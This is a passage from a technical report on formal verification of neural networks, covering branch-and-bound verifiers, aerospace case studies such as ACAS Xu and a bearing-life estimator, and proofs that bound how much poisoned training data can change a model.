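| Linear relaxation, α = 0 | 0 to 1 | verified | unknown | no |
| Linear relaxation, α = 1 | 0 to 0.5 | verified | verified | no |
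| SMT or mixed-integer programming | 0 to 0.5 | verified | verified | yes |

### Branch and bound

Linear relaxation gives exact limits here because only one neuron is undecided. If x instead runs from −1 to 1, the true output still lies between 0 and 0.5, but both neurons are undecided and the errors of the two triangles add up. The best limits linear relaxation can give are then −0.25 and 0.75, so both properties are unknown again.

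Most modern verifiers use branch and bound, which combines quickly computed bounds with case splitting, according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026). The verifier splits the problem into two subproblems and computes bounds for each. It drops any subproblem where the bounds prove the property and splits the rest again. The property holds once no subproblems remain, and it fails as soon as one yields a counterexample.

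Suppose the verifier splits the first neuron to prove that y is at most 0.6. If that neuron is off, x is negative and y = −h, which is at most 0. If it is on, y = x − h, and with α = 1 this is at most 0.5. Both bounds are below 0.6, so the property is proved.

Splitting the second neuron first works less well. Suppose the verifier keeps its initial limits for the first neuron, so that ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5·(x + 1). If the second neuron is off, x is below 0.5 and the limit on y is 0.75. If it is on, x is at least 0.5 and the limit on y is 1 − 0.5x, which is again at most 0.75. The verifier has to split both subproblems again and ends up with four subproblems.

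One of those four cases has the first neuron off and the second on, which requires an x that is both below 0 and at least 0.5. No such x exists, but plain CROWN cannot detect this because it does not use the conditions that the splits impose. It computes y = 0.5 − x for x from −1 to 1, gets an upper limit of 1.5, and has no undecided neuron left to split. Wang and colleagues point out that plain CROWN with branch and bound is therefore incomplete unless a slow linear-programming solver checks for empty cases.

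Their method, β-CROWN, adds each condition to the limit with a multiplier β that must not be negative. In the empty case both −x and x − 0.5 are supposed to be non-negative, so adding multiples of them cannot make an upper limit invalid:

y ≤ 0.5 − x + β₁·(−x) + β₂·(x − 0.5)

With β₁ = 10 and β₂ = 11, the right-hand side is −5 for every x, and larger multipliers can make it arbitrarily low. No output can be lower than every number, so the verifier concludes that the case is empty and discards it. As with α, every allowed β gives a valid limit. Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN with branch and bound is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

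Completeness depends on a ReLU network becoming linear once every neuron is fixed as on or off, whereas a sigmoid stays curved however often the verifier splits it. For this reason, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the verifier PyRAT as complete only for ReLU networks.

Limits that are quick to compute save time overall, even if they require more splitting. On 100 properties of one small image classifier, an older verifier that solved a linear program for each subproblem took 2,368 seconds on average and created about 1,000 branches. β-CROWN created about 208,000 branches but took only 118 seconds, because a graphics processor can bound many subproblems at once. Wang and colleagues took the older verifier's time from its developers' report, so part of the difference may come from the hardware.

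### Choosing what to split

A verifier can split either the input range or a neuron. PyRAT splits inputs for small problems and neurons for larger ReLU networks. An image has thousands of inputs, so halving the range of one pixel barely changes the limits.

The choice of neuron to split also matters, as the example showed. A rule called BaBSR quickly estimates how much splitting each undecided neuron would improve the limit. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses these estimates only to draw up a shortlist. It then computes the limits for each split on the list and keeps the split with the best result. In the example, it would find limits of 0.5 for the first neuron and 0.75 for the second, and choose the first. On the three image classifiers that Wang and colleagues used to compare the two rules, replacing BaBSR with FSB cut β-CROWN's average number of branches by 46% to 80% and its average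 time by 7% to 48%.

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, look two splits ahead, but only near the top of the search, where a bad choice does the most damage. One of their scores counts how many other neurons become decided in each half. If the counts are a and b, the score is

a·b / (a + b + 1)

A split that settles nine neurons in one half and one in the other scores about 0.8, while a split that settles five in each scores about 2.3. The formula gives even splits higher scores because a half that hardly changes leaves most of the problem unsolved.

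The benefit of lookahead depends on the verifier. On a benchmark based on neuron activation patterns, it raised the number of problems that Marabou solved with BaBSR from 30 to 47 out of 235. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that already used FSB, solved only two more problems with lookahead across six image classifiers, but its proofs that needed branch and bound were about 15% to 24% faster. Lookahead also adds a fixed amount of time, which can make easy problems slower. In Marabou, one easy problem went from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, while a hard one fell from 538 to 66 seconds.

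### Why the search for a counterexample comes first

Verifiers usually begin with an attack, which is a search for an input that violates the property. If the attack finds one, the property is false and no time is wasted trying to prove it. For example, the property "y is at least 0.1 for every x from 0 to 1" is false. An attack might start at x = 0.3, compute that the slope of y is 1, and lower x to reduce y. At x = 0.05, y is also 0.05, which violates the property.

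A failed attack does not prove that the property holds. If the attack starts at x = 0.8, the slope is zero and gives it no direction to follow, even though violating inputs exist. Starting from many points makes a missed violation less likely, but only a proof can rule one out.

α,β-CROWN runs an attack first, then tries to prove the property with linear limits alone, and only then begins to split. In the experiments of Davis and colleagues, the first two stages settled about a third of all the problems that the verifier solved. NNV follows a similar order. It tries sample inputs, then coarse sets, then tighter ones, and leaves the exact analysis until last.

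### What the newest verifiers add

Each split can double the number of subproblems, so recent work tries to settle them earlier. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness seen in the example, where the verifier split the second neuron but still used limits for the first neuron that it had computed for the whole range. Recomputing all the limits after each split would be too slow, since it took 10 seconds per subproblem on one network with three hidden layers.

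Clip-and-Verify, which is now part of α,β-CROWN, uses existing conditions to shrink the input range. In the example, if the second neuron is off, x is below 0.5, so the range becomes −1 to 0.5. The upper line for the first neuron then changes from 0.5·(x + 1) to (x + 1)/3, and the limit on y falls from 0.75 to 0.5. If the second neuron is on, x lies between 0.5 and 1, the first neuron is also on, and y = 0.5. The example now needs two subproblems instead of four. On the three-layer network, updating the limits this way took 0.3 seconds instead of 10.

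The verifier can also discard inputs for which it has already proved the property. For x from −1 to 1, one valid lower limit on y is −0.25x − 0.25. This limit is at least −0.1 whenever x is −0.6 or less, so only the range from −0.6 to 1 still needs to be checked.

With several inputs, the shrunken range is only an approximation. If two inputs a and b lie between 0 and 1 and must satisfy a + b ≤ 0.5, the smallest box containing all allowed points runs from 0 to 0.5 in both directions, but a + b can still reach 1 within it. The paper calls this quick way of shrinking the range relaxed clipping. Complete clipping applies the condition directly to each neuron's limits, which makes them tighter but takes longer.

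On a controller-stability benchmark, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5 million. On a benchmark of networks for computer systems, complete clipping created fewer subproblems than relaxed clipping but took more than twice as long. For a model of a small drone, α,β-CROWN without clipping had not finished after three days, while relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours and complete clipping in 22.

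Other additions let the verifier reuse information from cases it has ruled out. In the example, the second neuron can never be on while the first is off. NeuralSAT records such conflicts as logical rules, so it doesn't explore the same impossible combination again. BICCOS, another part of α,β-CROWN, uses the cases ruled out during branch and bound to derive extra linear conditions, called cutting planes, that link several neurons and tighten the relaxation.

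These additions have closed most of the gap on the digit benchmark. Attacks rule out robustness for all but 153 of the 200 images, and α,β-CROWN with cutting planes proves 152 of those robust. The gap is wider on a larger network that classifies colour photographs, where the best combination that Zhou and colleagues tested proved 103 of 200 images robust. Attacks ruled out all but 130, so 27 remained undecided.

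## What has verification found in aerospace networks?

In the ForMuLA project, EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on a network that estimates how much life a bearing in airborne equipment has left. Other engineers have applied these methods to networks that steer aircraft away from each other, predict structural stress and detect satellite faults.

### The bearing-life estimator

The estimator takes a window of recent measurements from several sensors at successive times. It is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small groups of weights at every position along the window. Maintenance crews on the ground use its output.

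The engineers replaced each global property with local ones at the points of the test data. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* checks these by combining abstract interpretation, which can prove a property, with simulation, which can refute it. Suppose the estimate at a test point is 500 hours and must stay between 450 and 550 when four readings change by up to 10%. If abstract interpretation gives limits of 470 and 530, it proves the property. If it gives 430 and 560, the result is unknown, and simulation runs the network on many inputs within the same 10% ranges. An output of 556 refutes the property. If the simulated outputs run only from 460 to 540, the property stays undecided, because the true extremes may lie anywhere between the simulated values and the computed limits.

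In its summary of the project, EASA names only one challenge, that the tools need further development to scale to machine-learning applications and suit them better.

Collins also entered the estimator in the 2022 verification competition. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) describes the public materials, which include the trained models, the test data and the procedure that generates the properties. The network has three versions, with 5,500 to 28,000 neurons. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 62 properties. The verifier nnenum proved 16 and refuted 45, each in less than four seconds, not counting start-up. Another verifier, α,β-CROWN, found a counterexample to the one property that nnenum left undecided.

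The table gives the best result by any tool on this benchmark and three others discussed below. The 2026 figures come from Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Properties | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Tools with this result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing life, 2022 | 62 | 16 | 45 | 1 | nnenum |
| Bearing life, 2026 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 | seven tools |
| ACAS Xu rules, 2022 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 | nnenum |
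| ACAS Xu monotonicity, 2026 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | four tools |

The 45 refutations of 2022 don't show that the estimator is bad. Some of the stability properties let readings change by 40%, far more than sensor noise, and an estimate of remaining life arguably should react to such a change. The share of proved properties rose from 26% to 73% between the two competitions, but this may be due to chance, because Collins's generator picks its test points at random. The share depends heavily on the points and ranges tested, so an authority could not use it to grade the network.

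### What a search would have missed

Most of the refutations did not need a verifier. In 2022, α,β-CROWN refuted 41 of the bearing properties within a tenth of a second each, which suggests that a quick attack was enough. Another entrant, CGDTest, a testing tool that only searches for violations by gradient descent, found counterexamples to 42 of the 46 false properties.

CGDTest gave wrong answers on the other four. It reported that one of these properties held, the same one that nnenum left undecided and α,β-CROWN refuted. nnenum refuted the remaining three in one to four seconds. CGDTest's search therefore found about nine in ten of the faults, and the verifiers found the rest.

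A search also can't produce the 16 proofs. nnenum completed each of them in less than a second, while its slowest answers were all refutations. The hard cases in this benchmark were therefore false properties with counterexamples that are hard to find, and a tester is also most likely to pass these properties by mistake.

The tools varied widely in speed. PeregriNN, which relies on linear programming, took about 14, 35 or 126 seconds per completed proof, probably depending on which of the three networks it was checking. On one false property, the verifier MN-BaB took 203 seconds to find a counterexample, while nnenum took about one second.

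### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 neurons in six layers. *Reluplex* made these networks the standard test case in 2017, although it timed out on rule φ7. According to Müller and colleagues, the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

Verifiers in the 2022 competition had to check rules φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks and the other six rules on one network each, a total of 186 problems. With a limit of 116 seconds per problem, nnenum solved all of them, including φ7. α,β-CROWN solved 185 and MN-BaB solved 156. Four years later, the verifier PyRAT took at most 2.1 seconds for each of the first 28 proofs in Ladner and colleagues' results.

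Part of this gain comes from hardware, since nnenum ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors. Part may also come from familiarity, since developers have tried their tools on the same ten rules for years and the competition lets them choose settings for each benchmark. Müller and colleagues list reducing this tuning as a goal for future competitions. A manufacturer may not get the same speed on a new network of the same size.

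In the monotonicity benchmark of 2026, by contrast, four tools refuted all 50 properties. Ordinary training does not force an output to rise or fall steadily, and a tiny reversal is enough for a counterexample. Suppose a score should fall as the intruder gets further away, but the network gives 40.00 at 5,000 feet and 40.01 at 5,010 feet. This violates monotonicity, yet the aircraft may receive the same advisory at both distances. To judge whether such a violation matters, engineers need to know how large it is and how much of the input space it affects. Mixed-integer programming can compute lower and upper bounds on the share of the input space where monotonicity fails.

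Checking all ten rules would still not show whether the networks meet their main requirement, which is to give the same advice as the lookup table they were meant to replace. A network could satisfy every rule and still advise a left turn where the table advises a right turn. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* points out that formal verification has been used to check selected rules, but not to show that the networks agree with the table across its whole input space.

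### Boeing's networks

Boeing's collision-avoidance network, which was trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward), gives the clearest example of an unexpected fault. Cofer summarises a 2023 study in which he and two colleagues checked the network with Marabou. They showed that the network always turns its aircraft away from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, as its designers expected. However, the network did not turn its aircraft away from an intruder coming towards it at the minimum distance.

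The fault occurs in head-on encounters, which are more urgent than overtaking ones. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 60 metres per second each close a gap of 2,750 metres in about 23 seconds. If one is overtaking the other at 10 metres per second faster, closing the same gap takes more than four and a half minutes. The network could have scored well in a test campaign made up mainly of overtaking encounters.

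A counterexample shows a fault exists, but not how to remove it. Cofer lists two open questions, which are how to improve the results of reinforcement learning and how much of the input space the checks had covered. In a flight demonstration of collision avoidance, Collins paired a neural-network planner with a backup planner and a monitor that could switch between them, so safety did not depend on a proof about the network alone.

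Two years earlier, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues (2021) used a verifier called Venus to study two other neural-network systems from Boeing. They asked under which conditions each system can operate safely, and used counterexamples to show where safety could not be guaranteed. Knowing these conditions is often more useful than a single yes or no. For example, if a property fails with sensor errors of 5% but holds with errors of 2%, engineers can specify a better sensor instead of rejecting the network.

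### Stress predictions and satellite faults

Airbus uses neural networks as surrogates, which are fast substitutes for simulations that take a lot of computing. For the stress predictor that Ducoffe describes, the local stability property covers every output at once. If the network predicts stress at 100 places in a structure, the property fails when even one prediction exceeds its limit. The surrogate must also be monotonic in some of its inputs. For example, a larger load may have to produce a larger predicted stress, while no such rule applies to the angle of the load.

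Counterexamples are easier to check for surrogates than for most learned models, because engineers can run the original simulation on the same loads. If the simulated stress also jumps, the network is right and the limits were too narrow; otherwise, the network is wrong. Engineers can't check the bearing estimator this way, because the verifier generates the readings and there is no real bearing whose remaining life they could measure.

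*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet and Elouazzani, 2025) describes work at Thales on an algorithm that detects faults in reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn a satellite. The algorithm processes sensor data with ordinary formulas, then passes the results to neural networks. Its designers had not planned for formal verification, and the whole algorithm can't currently be verified, so Longuet and Elouazzani used Marabou to check the local robustness of only the neural networks.

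That leaves the step between the sensor and the network unverified. Suppose the first stage divides a motor current of 1 by a wheel speed of 0.02 and passes 50 to the network. If noise lowers the measured speed to 0.01, the network receives 100 instead. A proof that the network's answer is stable when its input changes by 5% would not cover this case, although the sensor reading changed by only 0.01. To cover such cases, engineers would have to bound how much the first stage can magnify an error, then verify the network over the resulting wider range of inputs. Longuet and Elouazzani therefore present their method as a way to increase confidence in the algorithm's robustness.

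### Why the successes have few inputs

Networks with more neurons were not always harder to verify. The largest bearing network has more than 90 times as many neurons as an ACAS Xu network, yet nnenum settled almost every bearing property in under four seconds. In 2026, the same tool took 77 seconds for one of the ACAS Xu proofs. The bearing network's stability properties change 2 to 16 inputs around a single test point, so most neurons probably stay on or stay off across that range. The ACAS Xu rules cover wide ranges of distance, angle and speed, so many more neurons can switch on or off.

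When a network has few inputs, a verifier can handle wide input ranges by splitting them into pieces. If each input is also a physical quantity with a minimum and a maximum, engineers can write the requirement as a formula and judge whether a counterexample could occur in flight. Cofer describes the systems that could be approved first, even for highly critical functions, in almost the same way. These systems have a small number of well-defined sensor inputs with known limits, and they do not process images. He expects that complex networks will not yet be able to meet the objectives.

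But very dense testing is also feasible for such systems, and Cofer accepts it as another way to justify the absence of unintended behaviour. With 100 values for each of five inputs, there are 10 billion combinations, which a computer can test in under three hours at a million per second. The proof also covers the points between the grid values, where testing could miss a narrow fault. With 16 inputs, the same grid would have 10³² points, far too many to test. Formal methods therefore add most when there are too many inputs for a dense grid but the requirement can still be written down.

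*Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes a method from Collins for networks that approximate a function of a few bounded inputs. The method divides the input space into regions and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold everywhere in each region. Where the proof fails, it adds data and divides the region further.

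Suppose, for example, that the true function is known to increase, with a value of 40 at an input of 4 and 50 at an input of 5. Between these inputs, the true value lies between 40 and 50. If the network's outputs there rise from 41 to 49, its error could be as large as 9, above the threshold of 6. A new measurement at 4.5 gives a true value of 45, and the network also outputs 45. The error on each half can now be at most 5, so the proof succeeds on both. The argument depends on knowing that the true function increases. Without this or similar knowledge, the measurements would not limit the function's values between them. Clavière reports that the method verified the generalisation of a neural-network avionics function.

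EASA's research project on approving machine-learning applications, MLEAP, dealt with a wider range of inputs. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out, and their work on robustness and stability drew on ForMuLA's report. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* describes the project's task as recommending methods and tools for meeting the requirements on learned components. EASA lists three test cases: transcribing air-traffic radio, avoiding collisions between drones with ACAS Xu, and finding damage in images during maintenance. Only ACAS Xu has inputs for which engineers can readily write a rule like φ3. For the other two, a proof of local robustness could show that a little noise does not change the transcript or the damage report, but not that either is correct.

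## Can a proof bound how much changed training data would change the model?

All the proofs so far start from a finished network, but Objective LM-11 concerns the training that produces it. If a mechanic had recorded a few wear measurements wrongly, how different would the trained model be? Developers usually investigate this by retraining on altered data and comparing the results. But with 100 training points and up to five wrong yes-or-no labels, there are about 79 million possible data sets, and if the labels are measurements that may be slightly off, there are infinitely many. A proof has to cover every possible data set without training a model on each one.

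### Following every run at once

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), and *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extended it. AGT applies bound propagation to the training run instead of to a fixed network. The user specifies the allowed changes to the data, and AGT keeps a lower limit θ_L and an upper limit θ_U for every parameter θ after every training step. These limits form a box around the reachable parameter set, which contains all the parameter values that training could end with under those changes.

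Every run starts from the same parameters, so the box begins as a single point. Training then processes the data in groups called batches, one batch per step. For each point in the batch, AGT computes limits on the gradient that hold for every parameter setting in the current box and, if the point itself may change, for every allowed version of it. It combines these into limits G_L and G_U on the batch's average gradient and moves the box:

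θ_L,new = θ_L − η·G_U

θ_U,new = θ_U − η·G_L

Here η is the learning rate. Training subtracts the gradient, so the upper limit on the gradient gives the lower limit on the parameter, and vice versa.

Bounding the gradients is the hard part in a neural network. A verifier for a finished network multiplies uncertain values by known weights, but during training the weights are uncertain too. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the value it multiplies lies between −0.2 and 0.3, the product can be anything from −0.22 to 0.33. AGT bounds the outputs layer by layer, then works backwards through the layers to bound the gradients. A ReLU multiplies the gradient by 1 when it is on and by 0 when it is off, so if it could be either, AGT uses the whole range from 0 to 1. Sosnin and colleagues adapted CROWN to uncertain weights and found it tighter than plain intervals for deep networks but sometimes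 looser for shallow, wide ones, so they compute both and keep the tighter bound.

### At most k changed points

People usually know roughly how many training points are wrong, but not which ones. AGT therefore allows for up to k changed points when it combines the gradients. Suppose at most one point may change in a batch of five, whose gradients for one parameter are −4, −1, 0, 2 and 3, averaging 0. The table gives the upper limit for a batch of b points; the lower limit mirrors it.

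| Allowed change | Upper limit on the average gradient | Range in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Removing k points | Average of the b − k largest gradients | −0.75 to 1 |
| Replacing k points by arbitrary ones | (Sum of the b − k largest + k·κ) / b | −1.6 to 1.8, with κ = 5 |
| Altering k points within set limits | (Sum of all + the k largest possible increases) / b | −0.2 to 0.2, if altering a point shifts its gradient by up to 1 |

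For example, removing the point with gradient −4 raises the average to 1, the highest any single removal can produce. After the first step, the gradients are uncertain, so AGT puts their upper limits into these formulas.

An arbitrary new point could have an arbitrarily large gradient, so the average gradient would have no limit. The proof therefore covers replacements only if training clips every gradient to the range from −κ to κ. Removals and limited alterations need no change to the training procedure.

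The formulas are sound, but they are pessimistic because AGT applies them to each parameter separately. If removing point A raises one parameter most and removing point B raises another most, the box allows both rises at once, even though only one point can be removed when k = 1. AGT also allows k changes in every batch because it doesn't track where earlier changes occurred. A guarantee for the whole data set still covers only k changes in total, because all of them might fall in the same batch.

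### How the limits drift apart

Take the wear estimator again, with reading and wear rescaled so that both training pairs are (1, 1). The model is f(x) = θx, training starts at θ = 0 with η = 0.5, and the loss is ½(θx − y)². Each point's gradient is then θ − y. One label is exact and the other may lie anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, so the average label m lies between 0.95 and 1.05. Each step uses both points:

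θ_new = θ − 0.5·(θ − m)

At the first step θ is exactly 0, so the average gradient lies between −1.05 and −0.95, and θ moves to between 0.475 and 0.525. At the second step the gradient lies between 0.475 − 1.05 = −0.575 and 0.525 − 0.95 = −0.425. After the update, the lower limit on θ is 0.475 + 0.2125 = 0.6875 and the upper limit is 0.525 + 0.2875 = 0.8125.

| Step | Interval limits on θ | Width | True limits on θ | Width |
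|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 to 0.525 | 0.05 | 0.475 to 0.525 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.6875 to 0.8125 | 0.125 | 0.7125 to 0.7875 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.75625 to 0.99375 | 0.2375 | 0.83125 to 0.91875 | 0.0875 |

The intervals become too wide because θ occurs twice in the update. The upper limit of 0.8125 comes from using θ = 0.525 for the parameter being updated and θ = 0.475 inside the gradient, but no run can have both values at once. In a real run, a higher θ also has a higher gradient, which pulls it back, and the intervals lose this correlation. In this example, rewriting the update as 0.5·θ + 0.5·m, where θ occurs only once, gives intervals with the true widths. A neural network's gradient depends on all the parameters in too complicated a way for this simplification.

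The error compounds with each step. The interval width after n steps is 0.1·(1.5ⁿ − 1), which is 5.7 after ten steps, while the true width never exceeds 0.1. With two training points, the interval width passes 1 at the sixth step. With 100 points, only one of which has an uncertain label, it passes 1 at the sixteenth, so fifty times as much data delays this by only ten steps. A lower learning rate doesn't help if training has to get equally far. At η = 0.02, it takes 103 steps to bring θ as close to m as three steps do at η = 0.5, and by then the interval width is about 0.67 instead of 0.24.

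### From parameters to predictions

Engineers care more about a model's outputs than its parameters. Every run ends with parameters inside the final box, so any property that holds for all parameters in the box holds for all runs. After three steps in the example, the estimate at an input of 2 must lie between 1.51 and 1.99, while its true range is 1.66 to 1.84.

For a classifier, the method bounds the score of each class over the whole box. If "worn" scores between 4 and 6 and "healthy" between 1 and 3, the model answers "worn" no matter which allowed changes are made to the data. In AGT, such a prediction is called certified stable, and certified correct if the answer is also right. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs with a certified correct prediction, so no allowed change to the data can push test accuracy below it.

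Attackers sometimes poison training data to install a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally unless an input contains a certain trigger pattern. A proof that rules out such attacks has to cover changes to the test input as well as to the model's parameters.

Removal proofs could also help a maintenance team that discovers twenty of its old recordings came from a faulty sensor. If AGT has covered the removal of up to twenty points, the team can check which predictions are proven to stay the same after retraining without those recordings. Sosnin and colleagues suggest that a company could likewise keep using a model for its certified predictions after people ask for their data to be deleted, as long as the number of requests stays below the proof's limit.

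### Exact limits by mixed-integer programming

The lost correlations return if a solver considers the whole run as one problem. In the example, that problem has a single unknown label y and three equations:

θ₁ = 0.25·(1 + y),  θ₂ = 0.5·θ₁ + 0.25·(1 + y),  θ₃ = 0.5·θ₂ + 0.25·(1 + y)

The equations now share the variables y and θ₁, so each variable has the same value wherever it appears. The largest θ₃ for y between 0.9 and 1.1 is 0.91875, which is the true limit.

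A mixed-integer program extends this to k changed points with a switch s_i for each training point i, which is 1 if the point may change and 0 if it may not. If changes to an input x_i are limited to ε, the conditions are

x_i − ε·s_i ≤ x̃_i ≤ x_i + ε·s_i,  s₁ + s₂ + ... + s_N ≤ k

where x̃_i is the changed input and N is the number of training points. The same k points are now changed for every parameter and at every step. More switches record which neurons are on, as in the exact methods for finished networks.

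Multiplication is the new difficulty, because a weight and the value it multiplies can both be unknown. Their product is then quadratic, so solvers have to enclose it between flat surfaces and split the ranges of the unknowns until the enclosure is tight enough. For two numbers between 0 and 1, the standard enclosure allows the product to be anything from 0 to 0.5 when both numbers are 0.5, although the true product is 0.25. The program also needs a separate copy of all the parameters for every training step.

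Sosnin and colleagues measured how much computation the precision requires on a toy problem called half-moons, in which a model must separate two interlocking crescents of points. The model had ten parameters and was trained for 14 steps on 128 points, and one label could be flipped. The table shows the combined width of all ten parameter ranges.

| Method | Total width | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
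| Intervals | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Linear relaxation of the whole run | 207.7 | 2.6 minutes |
| Exact program, one step at a time | 198.5 | 4.8 minutes |
| Exact program, five steps at a time | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact program, whole run | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Retraining with every possible single flip confirmed the last row, since for each parameter some flip reached each limit. The interval total is therefore 22 times too wide. Solving one step at a time removes less than half of the excess, because the program keeps only a range for each parameter after each step. Solving five steps at a time took longer than solving the whole run at once, probably because each later window starts from ranges of possible parameter values, while the whole run starts from one known point. The linear relaxation is loose partly because it allows fractional switches, so one flip can be divided among many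 points.

When only one flip is allowed, retraining the model 128 times answers the question more simply than any proof. The program becomes useful when there are too many combinations of flips to retrain the model for each one.

Even exact limits on each parameter can leave the limits on predictions looser than necessary. Suppose two parameters are always equal, with values between 0.4 and 0.6, and the model's output is their difference. The output is always 0, but separate limits on the parameters also allow one to be 0.4 while the other is 0.6, so the calculated outputs range from −0.2 to 0.2. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, February 2026) also removes this imprecision by representing the changes to the data, the training run and the test of the finished model in a single mixed-integer program. The paper presents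 this as the first method for training-time attacks that is both sound and complete.

As it runs, the solver searches for more damaging data sets and proves tighter limits on the damage any allowed data set could do. If it has found five label flips that lower accuracy to 80% and proved that no five flips can lower it below 74%, the lowest accuracy five flips can cause is between 74% and 80%. When the worst damage found equals the proved limit, the answer is exact. If time runs out first, the proved limit still holds.

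The problems it has solved are small. All the models consist of a single linear layer, and each problem had an hour on eight processor threads:

- On the Iris flower data, with 80 training points and 16 training steps, up to eight points could be replaced by arbitrary ones. The solver's search for bad data sets did more to shorten the proof when Sosnin and colleagues added a routine that quickly retrains the model on promising candidates.
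- On a diabetes data set with 320 points, the attacker could shift 50 labels by up to 0.5. The worst choice made the training loss swing up and down instead of settling.
- On half-moons with 100 points, the solver found the exact worst case for up to five flipped labels. From six flips onwards it could only supply a proved limit within the hour.

The earlier incomplete methods, including AGT with intervals, had a certified accuracy of 0% on all three problems. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small data sets, in which each point has a large share of the average gradient. Intervals need a large data set to dilute each change, but the exact program needs a small one to finish, so both may well fail on a medium-sized training run with a few thousand points and a hidden layer.

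### How far the interval version reaches

The larger experiments all use intervals or the adapted CROWN. The table lists the models Sosnin and colleagues trained in 2024, with the time per training step with AGT and with ordinary training.

| Task | Part of the model in training | Data set | Training run | Time per step, AGT / ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | Network with 50 hidden neurons, about 650 parameters | 2.05 million records | One pass in batches of 10,000, so up to about 205 steps | 0.25 s / 0.12 s |
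| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Classifier on 32 features computed from each image | 60,000 images | 3 steps, each on all the images | 1.6 s / 1.1 s |
| Retina scans | Final dense layer of a small image network | 97,477 images | Two passes in batches of 6,000 | 0.96 s / 0.10 s |
| Steering a car | Dense layers of an image network, with 100, 50 and 10 neurons | 31,573 images | Two passes in batches of 10,000 | 53 s / 42 s |

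According to its paper, AGT usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. That was true for two of the four tasks and nearly true for the electricity network, but on the retina scans AGT took almost ten times as long. The time AGT takes is rarely the obstacle, and the runs are short because the limits become useless if training continues for long.

On the electricity data, the bounds on mean squared error remained informative even when every record in a batch could be slightly altered. They were looser for wider or deeper networks and tighter for larger batches. As in the worked example, a higher learning rate made the model learn faster but also made the bounds loosen faster.

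The retina experiment comes closest to a practical question. A network that had already learned to tell healthy scans from two kinds of diseased ones continued training on scans of a further condition, drusen, and only these new scans could contain errors. If the certified accuracy is below the network's accuracy before the extra training, the proof no longer shows that the new data did more good than harm. The certified accuracy fell to that earlier level when about 600 of the 3,000 drusen scans in a batch (20%) could have the wrong label. With correct labels but altered images, it fell below that level when the pixel values of about 500 scans could change by more than 0.02.

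Careful annotators would get far fewer than a fifth of the labels wrong, so this guarantee is useful. Sosnin and colleagues also labelled randomly chosen drusen scans as healthy and trained on the result. Accuracy dropped considerably but stayed within the proved limits. Such tests can't show how tight a limit is, because random errors are rarely the most damaging ones.

Backdoors were harder to rule out. If an attacker could alter each pixel of a test image by 0.009, the certified accuracy fell below 50% even with clean training data. The trained model was not stable enough under such changes, and no proof about the training data could fix that.

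In the steering experiment, a network that predicts steering angles from camera images was trained further on a video with difficult lighting. The limits widened as more labels were allowed to be wrong, at a rate that depended strongly on the size of each error. Both image experiments leave the earlier layers unchanged, which keeps the number of uncertain parameters small. However, the proof assumes that the data used to train those layers and the starting values of the other layers are fixed, so it doesn't cover poisoning of the original images.

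The bounds are loosest for classifiers with many classes, because their usual loss function combines the scores for all classes. In classification, wrong labels also loosen the bounds more than altered inputs do. In a half-moons test with 128 hidden neurons, flipping five labels widened the bounds about as much as slightly altering 200 points, because a flip moves the label across its entire range.

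### Decision trees and votes

Gradient descent takes many small steps, each of which adds to the error, while a decision tree makes only a few choices. To classify a bearing, it might test whether vibration exceeds 6 mm/s, then whether temperature exceeds 80 °C, and return the most common label among the training points with the same test results. The learning algorithm picks each test by how well it separates the labels.

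Drews and colleagues (2020), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, applied abstract interpretation to this procedure. Their method uses the full data set and a number k to represent every data set that can be made by removing up to k points. If an attacker added up to k points, the clean data set is one of these, so a proof that they all lead to the same prediction shows that the attack did not change it.

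Suppose 46 training points reach the same final group as the bearing, 40 labelled "worn" and 6 "healthy", and up to five points may be removed. At least 35 "worn" points remain, so the prediction can't change as long as the questions stay the same. But removing points might also make a different question score best. If thresholds of 6 mm/s and 6.5 mm/s score almost equally, the method has to follow both, and it proves that the prediction holds only if every path ends in "worn". A tree that asks three questions in a row has only three places where this uncertainty can grow. However, nearly tied questions multiply the paths, and trees are rarely chosen for images.

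*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one sub-model on each, and has the sub-models vote, which avoids the need to analyse the training itself. Each point's assignment to a part depends only on that point, so inserting or deleting one point affects only one part and leaves the other sub-models exactly as they were.

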